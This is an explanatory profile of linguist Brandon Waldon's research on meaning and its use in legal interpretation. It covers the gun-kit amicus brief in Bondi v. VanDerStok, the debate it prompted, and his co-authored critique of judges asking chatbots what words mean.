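# Brandon Waldon: from linguistics at Stanford to legal interpretation at Georgetown and South Carolina

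## Who is Brandon Waldon, and how did a linguist come to study legal texts?

Brandon Waldon is a linguist at the University of South Carolina who studies how context shapes what people take words to mean. Since the early 2020s he has applied that work to contracts, statutes and other legal texts. He and colleagues in law and linguistics have written an amicus brief (a written argument to a court from someone not party to the case) for a US Supreme Court case on gun parts kits, and an article warning judges against asking chatbots what words mean. Both his degrees are in linguistics, and he wrote nearly all his legal work with co-authors.

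Waldon comes from the Chicago suburbs. According to the University of South Carolina's profile *Brandon Waldon*, he earned a BA in linguistics at the University of Chicago in 2015 and a PhD in linguistics at Stanford in 2024. In between, he held a Fulbright scholarship at Leibniz-ZAS, a research institute in Berlin. According to his website, his Stanford advisers were Cleo Condoravdi, who works on the formal analysis of meaning, and Judith Degen, who studies language use through experiments and computer models.

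He spent 2024-25 as a postdoctoral fellow at Georgetown University in Washington. According to Georgetown's profile *Brandon Waldon*, his position was in the departments of computer science and linguistics and in the Massive Data Institute of the McCourt School of Public Policy. He was not on the law faculty, although one of his two mentors, Kevin Tobia, is a law professor. In August 2025 he became an assistant professor of linguistics and philosophy at South Carolina.

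### Semantics, pragmatics and probability

Semantics studies the literal meaning of words and sentences, while pragmatics studies what speakers convey beyond it in context. Suppose a host says, "Some of the guests have left." The sentence is literally true even if they all have, but most listeners will conclude that a few are still there. The philosopher Paul Grice's explanation was that listeners expect cooperative speakers to be as informative as they need to be, so they assume that a host who knew all the guests had left would have said "all".

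Much of Waldon's early work uses a mathematical version of Grice's idea, the Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. Waldon, in *Linguistic interpretation as inference under argument system uncertainty* (2020), gives its three steps, which in simplified form are:

- Literal listener: L0(state | utterance) ∝ truth of the utterance in that state (1 or 0) × prior probability of the state
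- Speaker: S1(utterance | state) ∝ exp(α × log L0(state | utterance) − cost of the utterance)
- Pragmatic listener: L1(state | utterance) ∝ S1(utterance | state) × prior probability of the state

The number α measures how strongly the speaker prefers the more informative utterance. In the simplest version of the guests example, there are two equally likely states ("some but not all" left, or "all" left), two possible utterances ("some" and "all"), an α of 1 and no costs. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each state a probability of 1/2, since the word is true in both. On hearing "all", the same listener is certain that all have left. If only some guests have left, the speaker says "some" with probability 1, because "all" would be false. If all have left, "some" would lead the literal listener to the right state with probability 1/2 and "all" with probability 1, so the speaker says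 "some" one time in three. The pragmatic listener works backwards from these choices. Since the two states were equally likely to begin with, the odds after "some" are 1 to 1/3 in favour of "not all", a probability of 3/4, up from 1/2. With α at 4, a value Waldon used in the 2020 paper, the probability rises to 17/18.

In *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions*, Waldon and Degen (2021) applied the model to a habit that Grice's principle does not predict. English speakers often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. They add unneeded colour words far more readily than unneeded size words, although the standard model predicts equal rates. Spanish speakers, who usually put the adjective after the noun, add unneeded colour words less often than English speakers do.

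Waldon and Degen combined two existing repairs. One, from earlier work by Degen and colleagues, treats adjectives as slightly unreliable, with colour words (0.95) more reliable than size words (0.8). Among a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, "the small pin" leads a literal listener to the right object with probability 0.67, and adding the redundant "blue" raises this to 0.79. If a small red pin replaces the big blue one, "the blue pin" is enough, and adding the redundant "small" raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.94. The other repair has the speaker choose word by word, so the order of adjective and noun matters. The combined model reproduced the preference for colour and the difference between English and Spanish, but these were patterns that other researchers had already reported, and Waldon and Degen ran no new experiment. For Spanish phrases with two adjectives,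 they relied on four native speakers, who disagreed about the word order.

### "Must" and "might"

Waldon's dissertation is about epistemic modality, the kind of possibility and necessity that depends on what someone knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example that, given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow. In the linguist Angelika Kratzer's classic theory, "it must be raining" is true if it is raining in every possible situation that fits what the speaker knows and assumes, and "it might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one of them. Rival theories treat "must" and "might" as expressing likelihood.

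In the 2020 paper, Waldon objected to the two camps' shared assumption that speakers are certain of their own premises. In his example, everyone agrees that a match was wet and that somebody struck it, and the speaker says, "The match must have lit." A listener learns from this that the speaker believes the match lit and has little confidence in the rule that wet matches do not light. Waldon built a Rational Speech Act model of a listener who draws both conclusions at once, and whose view of an irrelevant rule (that lit matches are hot) does not change. He tested the model only in simulation, without human listeners, so the result shows little more than that the model can reproduce the intuition.

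Waldon used human participants in *Epistemic must and might*. Someone who asks about the weather and hears "It must be raining" expects to be able to work out the speaker's reasons, but someone who hears "It's raining" doesn't. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern had given a pragmatic explanation. On his account, the listener wonders why the speaker avoided the simpler sentence and concludes that the speaker wanted to draw attention to some shared evidence. Waldon looked for situations in which the speaker has a different, obvious reason to avoid the simpler sentence. In one, Brian meets Jill just after her calculus exam and sees that she is distressed. He did not take the exam, so "It was a difficult exam" would sound odd from him, while "It must have been a difficult exam" is fine.

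Waldon asked 225 people to each rate one such remark on a seven-point scale for whether the speaker was in a position to make it. In all five stories, "must" scored higher than the plain sentence, whose average never rose above the middle of the scale. Waldon argued that listeners can explain the choice of "must" in these stories without considering shared evidence, but still need the evidence to be visible, so that requirement has to come from the word's meaning.

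The experiment supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Every story supplied the evidence (Jill's distress, for instance), so the experiment did not test cases where it is missing. For those, Waldon relied on his own judgement of examples. He also conceded exceptions, such as a man who shouts downstairs to ask where his shirt is and happily accepts "It must be in the washing machine" without being given any argument for it.

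Some linguists value computer models as a way to test existing theories with numbers. In *dissertation project*, his summary of the dissertation *Probabilistic language understanding and formal linguistic theory: The case of epistemic modality*, Waldon claims that modelling also raises questions that had not come up in the older theories. He argues that Kratzer's theory and its probabilistic rivals turn out to be more alike than earlier comparisons had suggested once they are put into the same model of a reasoning listener. The summary also describes a second case study, not reflected in the dissertation's final title, on words such as "vehicle" and "electronic device", which led him towards law.

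### Why judges face questions about language

"Vehicle" is an artifact noun, a word for something people make for a purpose, like "table" or "weapon". Rules often contain such nouns. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles.

How a judge should answer depends on a theory of interpretation. Textualists think judges should interpret a law by the linguistic meaning of its text, not by its purpose or its drafters' intentions. Purposivists readily consult evidence of what the legislators were trying to achieve. Textualists commonly look for a text's ordinary meaning, which is what it would communicate to an ordinary reader of the language, so part of a judge's work becomes answering factual questions about speakers of English. LegIT,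 Georgetown's Legal Interpretation and Technology Lab, lists some that have reached American courts, including whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping" and whether a fish is a "tangible object".

Judges usually interpret legal texts using dictionaries and canons, which are traditional rules of thumb for reading legal language. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez connects the spread of both tools to the rise of modern textualism. Martínez also expects them to matter more now that the Supreme Court has overturned Chevron deference, under which courts accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges occasionally also cite surveys or corpora (large searchable collections of text), as Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) observe in *Not ready for the bench*, which Waldon co-wrote.

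Waldon's first contribution to this debate came from semantics. In *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation* (2023), Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues showed people rules such as "No electronic devices are allowed in the theater", each with twelve pictures, and asked which objects would break (or, for some rules, satisfy) the rule. The study used twelve rules and, after exclusions, had 188 participants. Each rule appeared either alone or with a sentence explaining its purpose, for example that the managers worried about distracting light. The stated purpose changed the answers for some objects but made little difference for most. Participants picked a flashlight most often when the worry was light, and they picked a boombox less often when the worry was light than when it was noise. They almost never picked a candle, which gives off light but is clearly not an electronic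 device.

In the model that the four linguists fitted to these answers, an object's score is a weighted average of two ratings, one for how good an example of the noun it is and one for how much it has the feature the rule-maker cares about. The best estimate of the weight on the first rating was 0.758, where a weight of 1 would mean that readers ignore purpose. For example, an object that is a doubtful electronic device (0.5) but gives off a lot of light (1) would have its score raised from 0.5 to about 0.62. A perfect example of an electronic device that gives off no light would drop from 1 to about 0.76. Over the whole data set, the model's correlation with the real answers was 0.919, a modest improvement on the 0.896 for a model without purpose. The improvement came mainly from the minority of objects whose treatment varied.

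Perhaps the meaning of "electronic device" stayed fixed, and participants applied the rule more loosely or made exceptions to it. Waldon and colleagues accept that exceptions play some part, but argue that a manager can naturally add "for our purposes, a flashlight counts as an electronic device", which sounds like settling what the noun covers. If they are right, the textualists' contrast between text and purpose becomes hard to draw for nouns like these, because readers use the purpose to work out what the text means. They declined to tell judges what to do about it. The experiment also gave each reader a single, clear purpose for the rule, which statutes often fail to provide.

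### The insurance study

If ordinary meaning is a fact about readers in general, a judge's own sense of a word is good evidence only when other readers share it. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) asked how well people can tell whether others share their reading. Madigan Brodsky and Degen worked with Waldon in Stanford's linguistics department, and the fourth author, Megan Ma, was at the law school's Center for Legal Informatics. They started from a 2008 experiment by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, in which both lay people and American judges overestimated how many others would read an insurance policy as they did. That experiment had only four critical scenarios, built on two terms, "pollution" and "earth movement".

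The new study used 46 situations in three versions each, for a total of 138 scenarios. In one situation, Tom's home insurance covers wind damage, defined as damage from winds of at least 55 mph. In the version the researchers expected to be covered, such a wind damages his roof. In the version they expected not to be covered, Tom is working on the roof in such a wind when a loud ring from his phone makes him drop his heavy toolbox, which damages the roof. In the controversial version, the wind drives waves from a nearby lake into the house. Participants said whether the claim was covered (Yes, No or Can't Decide) and then guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The researchers recruited 1,380 people online and kept 1,338. Each participant read one scenario of each version, all from different situations.

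On the controversial scenarios, participants overestimated agreement with their own reading by about 15 percentage points on average, an error psychologists call false consensus bias. The size of the error varied a good deal between scenarios, and where most people did agree, participants sometimes guessed slightly too low. The researchers had also expected more agreement on the scenarios they thought were plainly not covered, where only 72% of answers were No, compared with 89% Yes in the plainly covered ones. They suggested that participants may have leaned towards the policyholder, or that the researchers themselves had shown the bias they were studying.

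The error matters because several legal rules apply only when a text is unclear. Under the principle of *contra proferentem*, for instance, courts read an unclear contract term in favour of the party who did not draft it. A judge who wrongly believes that everyone shares the insurer's reading will find the term clear and not apply the principle. The 2023 participants were lay people, so the smaller 2008 experiment is still the direct evidence about judges.

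Waldon and colleagues then tried to predict the answers with a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 each scenario and had it fill in how many of 100 English speakers would think the claim was covered. Without examples, it answered "ninety" or "eighty" 98% of the time, and its answers accounted for 19% of the variation in the human answers. With nine worked examples, they accounted for 33%. Some of its answers were far off. In one scenario, lightning causes a power cut, and a man takes a candle up to his attic, drops it and burns down most of his roof. Only 3% of participants called this storm damage, but even with examples the model's most frequent answer was "ninety".

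That model is long out of date, and we can't judge current models by its scores. The authors warned that a lawyer could use an LLM just to confirm a reading already in mind, but they also thought that more data of this kind might make LLMs useful for predicting how people read.

### The collaborators

Waldon pursued these questions with a group that formed around Georgetown. Tobia, the law professor, works on statutory interpretation, textualism and empirical methods, and belongs to the experimental jurisprudence movement, which studies legal concepts partly by testing how people use them. Nathan Schneider, Waldon's other mentor, is a computational linguist, and LegIT's *People* lists him and Tobia as the lab's directors. Before Waldon's fellowship ended, Supreme Court justices had cited one of Schneider's analyses in a major firearms case, according to Stanford Law School's biography *Nathan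 Schneider*. Waldon, Schneider and three others also began Legal-CGEL, a collection of sentences from US statutes with their grammatical structure marked by hand.

Two more computational linguists, Amir Zeldes and Ethan Wilcox, joined Waldon, Schneider and Tobia for the article on LLMs, which the *Georgetown Law Journal* published in November 2025. Waldon, Schneider and Tobia also worked with two semanticists, James Pustejovsky and Waldon's former adviser Condoravdi, on an article about artifact nouns in statutes, which LegIT's *Academic Research* dates to June 2025. Pustejovsky's 1995 book *The Generative Lexicon* argued that a thing's purpose can be part of the meaning of its name.

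## How has Waldon applied linguistics to disputed legal texts?

In 2024 Waldon, Tobia and colleagues used Pustejovsky's theory in an amicus brief to the Supreme Court in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, a case about guns sold as kits of parts. Waldon had already co-written a brief in an immigration case, *Campos-Chaves v. Garland*, and that brief cautioned against equating ordinary English with formal logic. In *VanDerStok*, unlike in *Campos-Chaves*, the majority adopted much of the linguists' analysis.

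### Is a kit of gun parts a firearm?

The Gun Control Act of 1968 regulates the sale of firearms through requirements such as dealer licences, background checks and serial numbers. Companies have sold gun parts kits without meeting any of these requirements. The buyer assembles the gun at home, sometimes after finishing a part or two with ordinary tools. In a government test, one person turned a "Buy Build Shoot" kit from the company Polymer80 into a complete gun in 21 minutes. Police recover tens of thousands of such weapons a year, according to *Reading Law with Linguistics* (Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2025), the article that grew out of the brief.

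Leaving antiques aside, the Act defines a "firearm" as any of these:

- (A) any weapon, including a starter gun, that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so
- (B) "the frame or receiver of any such weapon"
- (C) a muffler or silencer
- (D) a destructive device, such as a bomb

The frame or receiver is the part of a gun that holds the firing mechanism. In 2022 the ATF, the federal agency that administers the Act, issued a rule interpreting (A) to include kits that a buyer can readily complete, and (B) to include some unfinished frames and receivers. Jennifer VanDerStok and other buyers and sellers challenged the rule. A district court in Texas and then the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the agency had gone beyond the statute. Because the challengers attacked the rule as a whole, the Supreme Court had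 to decide only whether the definition could cover at least some of the kits on the market.

"Firearm", "weapon", "frame" and "receiver" are artifact nouns. In Pustejovsky's theory, the meaning of an artifact noun has four facets. For "table", the constitutive facet concerns a table's parts, the formal facet what distinguishes it from other objects, the potential facet what it can be used for, and the design facet how it came into being. Context determines which facets matter. For example, "Noel began a novel" can mean that Noel began reading one (the potential facet) or writing one (the design facet).

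The same goes for unfinished objects. Whether an unassembled table counts as a table depends on the context. A table still in its IKEA box counts when someone mentions buying a table for the kitchen, but not when someone asks you to put dinner on the table.

An object classified by its function needs only the potential to perform it. A parked car, for example, is still a vehicle. Waldon and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between enough potential and too little. They discuss the government's example of a bicycle shipped without pedals, or with a seat tube that the buyer must cut to length. Either would count as a bicycle to a customer who ordered one, but a customer who received a lump of aluminium and other raw materials could ask for a refund, even if there was enough to make a bicycle.

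In *VanDerStok*, the context was the statute itself. Part (A) refers to what a weapon is designed to do and what it can readily become, which draws attention to the design and potential facets and away from physical form. A second, more traditional argument was that courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant, and the words about design and conversion would be redundant if (A) covered only finished, working guns.

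Part (B) was harder for the linguists because it has no such wording. They relied on "any such weapon", an anaphor, meaning that its interpretation depends on an earlier expression. It refers back to the weapons in (A), some of which are unfinished. They inferred that (A) and (B) share a context, in which an unfinished frame can count as a frame.

They also collected evidence of how people use the words. Some sellers described their kits as firearms, including one who advertised a build kit as "a powerful and compact firearm". In a survey of ordinary Americans, 65% of participants considered parts kits to be firearms without further context, compared with 73% of those who saw wording modelled on the statute's definition. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is modest. Judgements about gun kits did not perfectly match judgements about other kits, such as bicycle kits,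 which is a reason for judges to be careful with comparisons to furniture.

### What the Court took from linguistics

In March 2025 the Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, cited the brief and called the key terms artifact nouns. He reasoned that people sometimes use such nouns for unfinished objects when the intended function is clear. His examples, which were close to the linguists' own, were an author who calls her unfinished manuscript a novel and a friend who calls an unassembled IKEA purchase a table. He thought the Polymer80 kit's name made its function obvious. He also accepted that the category has a vague boundary, and compared it to the ancient puzzle of when a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. Some kits may be too incomplete or too hard to assemble to count as weapons, but the Court left the question of where to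 draw that line for later cases.

Gorsuch read "frame" and "receiver" in (B) in light of "weapon" in (A), because (B) refers back to (A). He reasoned that if Congress used "weapon" to cover some unfinished objects, it probably used "frame" and "receiver" the same way in the same provision.

This success was unusual for a linguistics brief. In *Linguistics and Textualism* (2026), Tobia and Waldon cite a count of 33 such briefs over nearly a century and note that majority opinions had cited only two of them. The other was in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, where Justice Scalia dismissed it.

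It is much less clear that the brief changed the result. The government had used the IKEA comparison in its own petition, and the words "designed" and "converted" were in the statute. But Gorsuch and Justice Brett Kavanaugh had earlier voted against a temporary order that kept the rule in force, so at least two justices in the majority were not certain votes for the government. Tobia and Waldon accept that nobody can prove what moved the justices, and that worries about untraceable guns may have played a part. They also openly welcome the outcome as sensible gun regulation. That is relevant when weighing expert evidence offered in support of one side, though it doesn't make their analysis wrong.

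Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the majority had replaced traditional interpretation with "novel linguistic labels". He argued that the ordinary meaning of "weapon" does not include a kit of parts, and that how people talk in casual conversation was irrelevant because readers expect more precision from a statute. He added that the artifact-noun argument showed at most that the statute was ambiguous, in which case the court should rule against the government under the rule of lenity (that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour).

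Tobia and Waldon point out that Thomas himself had relied on general dictionaries in *Garland v. Cargill*, a gun case from the year before. But they concede that everyday examples are easy to cherry-pick and that talk about IKEA tables may differ from statutory language in ways that matter. As for novelty, the term was new to court opinions, but the distinction between artifacts and natural things goes back to Aristotle.

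### Jesse Cross's critique

A longer attack came from Jesse Cross, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, where Waldon now teaches, in *Amending Linguistic Textualism* (2026). Cross treats *VanDerStok* as the start of a new method, "Linguistic Textualism". He argues that it ignores how Congress has amended a statute, isolates single words, and neglects technical meanings. Tobia and Waldon wrote their essay partly as a reply, and the two pieces appeared in the same issue of the *New York University Law Review*.

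Cross's charge about single words is the weakest. Cross is thinking of cases that the Court decided on words such as "because", "so" and "a". But the linguists' main argument in *VanDerStok* was that nobody can interpret "firearm" or "frame" without the surrounding text. Cross also faults them for neglecting the purposes that Congress wrote into the law. Tobia and Waldon meet this charge by answering that those purposes support both sides. In the October 1968 act, Congress said that it aimed to help fight crime but did not want to put undue burdens on law-abiding gun owners, and it repeated the second point in 1986.

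The charge about technical meanings is stronger. The statute's definition of "firearm" is plainly artificial, since it includes silencers and excludes guns made before 1899. "Frame" and "receiver" are terms that gun specialists use. When Gorsuch showed a photograph of an unfinished frame and asked what else one would call it, Cross thought the question misplaced. He notes that more Americans own game consoles than guns, but that it is hard to imagine a court showing a picture of a graphics processor and asking the same thing. He also objects that the wording survey participants read omitted the oddest parts of the definition, such as the silencers.

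Tobia and Waldon reply that everyone in the case, including the linguists and both sides of the Court, understood that the statute gives "firearm" a specialised meaning. Pustejovsky's theory applies to technical language as much as to conversation. They also cite earlier research in which ordinary people readily recognised technical terms in laws and expected them to have legal meanings. This is a good answer to the claim that linguistics has no room for technical meaning, but it is less complete as an answer about this case. The survey tested lay readers' understanding of part (A), which is only indirect evidence of what "receiver" meant to specialists or to Congress in 1968. The sellers' advertisements come from the gun trade, but they are recent.

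Cross's reading of "any such weapon" is a further difficulty. He argues that "such" in legislative drafting only shows which meaning of a term applies. On his reading, the phrase limits (B) to gun frames, as opposed to picture frames, but doesn't specify how finished a gun frame must be. The linguists agree that the phrase restricts what (B) covers in this way, since it excludes the metal receiver of a toy gun. Their further inference, from unfinished weapons to unfinished frames, is reasonable, but the grammar doesn't require it.

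Cross also finds it odd to speak of a "weapon" that can be converted into a gun if the unconverted kit is already a weapon. Nobody, he says, buys a bookshelf that can be converted into book shelving. Tobia and Waldon see no puzzle, because firearms are just one kind of weapon. A knife is a weapon but not a firearm, and a gun parts kit is, in their view, both. Their answer works only if the kit already counts as a weapon, which is the point in dispute, so it depends on the rest of their argument about artifact nouns.

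The charge about amendments is the most interesting because it matters well beyond guns. Cross had earlier found that 95% of the Court's statutory cases in its 2022 term involved amended statutes. He argues that in *VanDerStok* the justices treated a text enacted in stages as if Congress had written it all at once. The word "weapon" was in a federal definition of "firearm" by 1938, but the Court looked it up in dictionaries from the 1960s. The Court also conflated two 1968 laws, one from June and one from October, that are almost a thousand pages apart in the official record of statutes.

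Tobia and Waldon object that the 1938 law is not part of the current one. Congress repealed it in June 1968, put a new text in the US Code, and replaced that text in October. The disputed definition has not changed since then. They therefore consider the other words in the 1968 definition better evidence of what "weapon" means there than the words around it in the repealed act.

They also show that the history can support either side. The 1938 definition included "any part or parts" of a weapon, but Congress dropped those words in 1968. Thomas and a gun-rights group inferred that Congress had narrowed the law, which Gorsuch called perhaps the challengers' best argument. Cross instead links the deletion to the new serial-number requirements.

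The reply works for this statute, since 1968 is the sensible date for a definition Congress enacted that year. It does not solve the general problem, and Tobia and Waldon don't claim it does. They agree that statutory history can matter and that amendments make it hard to say which year's "original" meaning counts. Their example is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 case on discrimination against gay and transgender workers. All the opinions focused on what the law meant in 1964, but Congress did not extend it to government employers like Clayton County until 1972. A survey that shows people today's text without its history, as the linguists' survey did, cannot solve that problem.

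The two sides still reach similar results. Cross's method also leads him to conclude that the Act can cover kits, mainly because of its words about conversion. On unfinished frames and receivers, he calls the research on artifact nouns "especially insightful". He adds that committee reports show the Congress that put "frame" and "receiver" in the Act understood them to cover unfinished items. Those reports are better evidence about 1968 than anything in the survey, and they support the linguists' conclusion.

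### The limits that Tobia and Waldon concede

Tobia and Waldon do not present linguistics as a way to settle most cases. Judges also need, for instance, a theory of precedent, which linguistics cannot supply. Sometimes a text has no single right reading, and careful linguistic work may only make a judge more confident that the language leaves the question open. In other cases, the best linguistic argument may lead to an abhorrent practical result.

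Linguistic evidence can also count against textualist judges. Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency very significant powers unless Congress said so clearly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett defended the doctrine by comparing Congress and an agency to a parent and a babysitter. Tobia and two other colleagues tested her example on members of the public, and the vast majority did not share her intuition.

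The theory of artifact nouns also bears on the contrast between text and purpose, which the 2023 experiment had already made less clear. In reply to Hart's rule about vehicles in the park, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a military truck mounted there as a memorial. Waldon and colleagues suggest that "vehicle" in such a rule refers to things that function as vehicles, so the memorial is not a vehicle in the relevant sense. Many readers instead think the example shows that a rule's purpose must sometimes override its words.

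### "Physically restrained"

The second dispute concerned the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when sentencing. Under the robbery guideline, an offender faced a higher recommended sentence if anyone "was physically restrained" to aid the robbery or the escape. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber held a cashier at gunpoint without physical contact. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, followed its own precedents and upheld the increase. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed in a separate opinion, for which he also consulted chatbots.

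The appeals courts were split. Like the Eleventh Circuit, the First, Fourth and Tenth had applied the increase when a robber kept victims in place with a gun. Others, including the Second, Third and Seventh, had required something more physical than pointing a gun and giving an order.

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that the phrase "physically restrained" is ambiguous. "Physically" can describe the means of restraint, such as a rope or a locked door, or what is being restrained, which is the victim's physical movement. "Verbally restrained" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can describe a man who stops because someone shouts at him or a man who chooses his words carefully.

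A common test for ambiguity is whether one can both affirm and deny a sentence about the same event without contradiction. The cashier example passes this test. One can truthfully say that the robber restrained the cashier verbally and not physically, since he used a threat and no rope, or that he did restrain the cashier physically, since the cashier could not safely move. The appeals courts could therefore agree on all the facts and on what each word meant, and still disagree about what the phrase meant.

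The surrounding text favours restraint by physical means, though it doesn't completely settle the matter. The guidelines defined the phrase as forcible restraint and gave the examples of a victim "being tied, bound, or locked up". Each example is a physical way of holding someone, so a reader who takes the examples as a guide to the general term will conclude that it means physical restraint. The robbery guideline also had a separate increase for using a gun, so on the broader reading many armed robbers would receive two increases for much the same conduct. However, the words "such as" introduced the examples, so the list was open, and one can argue that a threat at gunpoint is forcible.

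The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, took up the disagreement in early 2025. In February, members of Waldon's group and Jonathan Wroblewski, a former Justice Department official, sent it a comment letter. In April the Commission adopted an amendment, effective November 1, 2025. Under the new wording, the test is whether someone's freedom of movement was restricted "through physical contact or confinement", close to the reading that the surrounding text already supported. The Commission had published its proposal before it received the letter, and several appeals courts had taken the narrower view for years, so the timing is no evidence that the linguists caused the change.

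## Why do Waldon and his co-authors warn judges against asking chatbots what words mean?

Newsom first consulted chatbots a few months before *Deleon*, in an insurance case about a trampoline. In both cases he asked them for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term and treated their answers as some evidence of that meaning. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon and colleagues call this a direct query and argue that judges should not rely on such queries, although they see another use for chatbots. Newsom's opinions are their main example, but they note that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law.

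### The trampoline and the thirty answers

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, dug a pit for a trampoline in a family's backyard and built retaining walls with a decorative wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued Snell. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", but the insurer refused to defend him. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), the Eleventh Circuit sided with the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. On his insurance application, Snell had answered "No" when asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

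Newsom agreed with that result, but he had already spent many hours on the meaning of "landscaping" and described that work in a separate opinion. Dictionaries had not helped much. Some definitions focused on plants, which would leave out paths and accent lights. Others required an improvement in appearance, which would leave out regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why and did not want to decide by instinct.

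One of Newsom's law clerks asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It answered that landscaping means altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave examples such as paths and fences. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it could be, and Google's Bard answered that it depended on how broadly one defined the word. Newsom at first thought the idea of consulting chatbots was ludicrous, but ended as "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

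In *Deleon* the disputed words were "physically restrained". According to the National Law Review, Newsom thought a phrase of several words might be a little harder to interpret than a single word. ChatGPT's definition mentioned physical force or some kind of device. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave two slightly different answers to the same question, which troubled him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Google's successor to Bard) the question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The thirty answers varied in wording but largely defined the phrase as involving touch or a tangible object. This reassured Newsom, since people would not all define the phrase in identical words either.

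The chatbots' answers decided neither case. In *Deleon*, precedent bound the court to the broader reading, which Newsom thought mistaken, according to *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, a commentary from the think tank AEI. Rosenbaum wrote the court's opinion and a separate one that also criticised the precedent (*United States v. Deleon*, 2024). The separate opinion relied on dictionaries and on the rule against redundant words, since "physically" would add nothing if every kind of restraint counted. A judge could therefore reach the conclusion the chatbots supported without using them.

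Newsom took chatbots seriously mainly because of their training data. He noted that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, learned from more than 400 billion words, and he understood such data to range from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. A model with that training should reflect how ordinary people use words. He also thought that chatbots could use context, for example to tell a baseball bat from the animal. They are cheap, and judges lack the time and money for large surveys. A judge can also publish the questions put to a chatbot and its answers, whereas judges rarely explain why they picked one dictionary definition over another.

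He also acknowledged that chatbots make things up, that they may underrepresent people who write little online, and that lawyers could shop around for the answer they want. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it mentioned only the sled, not the stocking cap that the word also means in parts of the United States. He came to think that the trampoline question was the wrong one to ask, because chatbots are better suited to explaining a word in general than to applying it to the facts of a case. He recommended trying several prompts and models, and using the answers only alongside dictionaries and the other usual tools.

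### How developers build a chatbot

Waldon and colleagues think that much of the optimism about chatbots comes from misunderstanding how companies make them. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. After "For a long time I went to bed", a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In pretraining, developers start with random numerical settings and adjust them to improve the model's predictions on a vast amount of text.

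A model with only this training continues a text rather than answering it. When the authors asked for a haiku about Georgetown's football team, OpenAI's older davinci-002 produced a sentence about winners receiving a free pass to the next game, as if the request came from a competition notice. GPT-4o wrote a haiku. The difference comes partly from instruction tuning, further training on pairs of requests and answers. Developers then train the model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people or other AI systems have rated highly.

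When someone asks the finished chatbot a question, the company adds a hidden system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The software picks the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

### Everyday language and correct answers

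Waldon and his co-authors reject four beliefs about chatbots, starting with Newsom's main reason, that chatbots learn from everyday language. They expect the pretraining text to be the most natural part of the data, but even that includes computer code and a growing amount of text by earlier models. Developers write instruction data, or generate it automatically, to make the model useful. One early project adapted 62 existing datasets, many designed by researchers for tasks such as translation and summarising. The rated answers come from exchanges between a person and a machine, or between two machines. Companies such as OpenAI keep their data secret, so outsiders cannot check how far it departs from ordinary English.

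Newsom's description of the data was therefore incomplete, but that doesn't show that the later training makes a chatbot worse at identifying ordinary meaning. Waldon and his colleagues did not measure the effect of that training, and they cite work by the law professor Jonathan Choi in which the effect varied with the question and the model.

The later training rewards correct answers, but Waldon and his co-authors point out that developers also reward other qualities, such as safety, and that the people who write and rate the examples can be poor judges of language. In a public instruction dataset from the company Hugging Face, the suggested paraphrases of "what we have expected" include "what we have waited" and "what we have accustomed". In a dataset from Nvidia, a model listed "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung". On a scale from 0 to 4, raters gave this answer 3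 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, although Nvidia had screened them for English and had others check their work. The authors acknowledge that they found only a few bad examples in two datasets. These examples show that such errors get through, but not how common they are or how much they affect a chatbot's answers.

### Can a chatbot report what it has learned?

Even with perfect data, asking a model directly what a word means would be a problem, because it assumes that a model that has learned how people use "landscaping" can also describe what it has learned. But a model can produce a statement such as "this counts as landscaping" by imitating statements about language from dictionaries, textbooks and internet forums. Some of those statements are wrong. On one forum, a user advises that the noun after "any" should always be singular, but then accepts "any of these boys" as correct.

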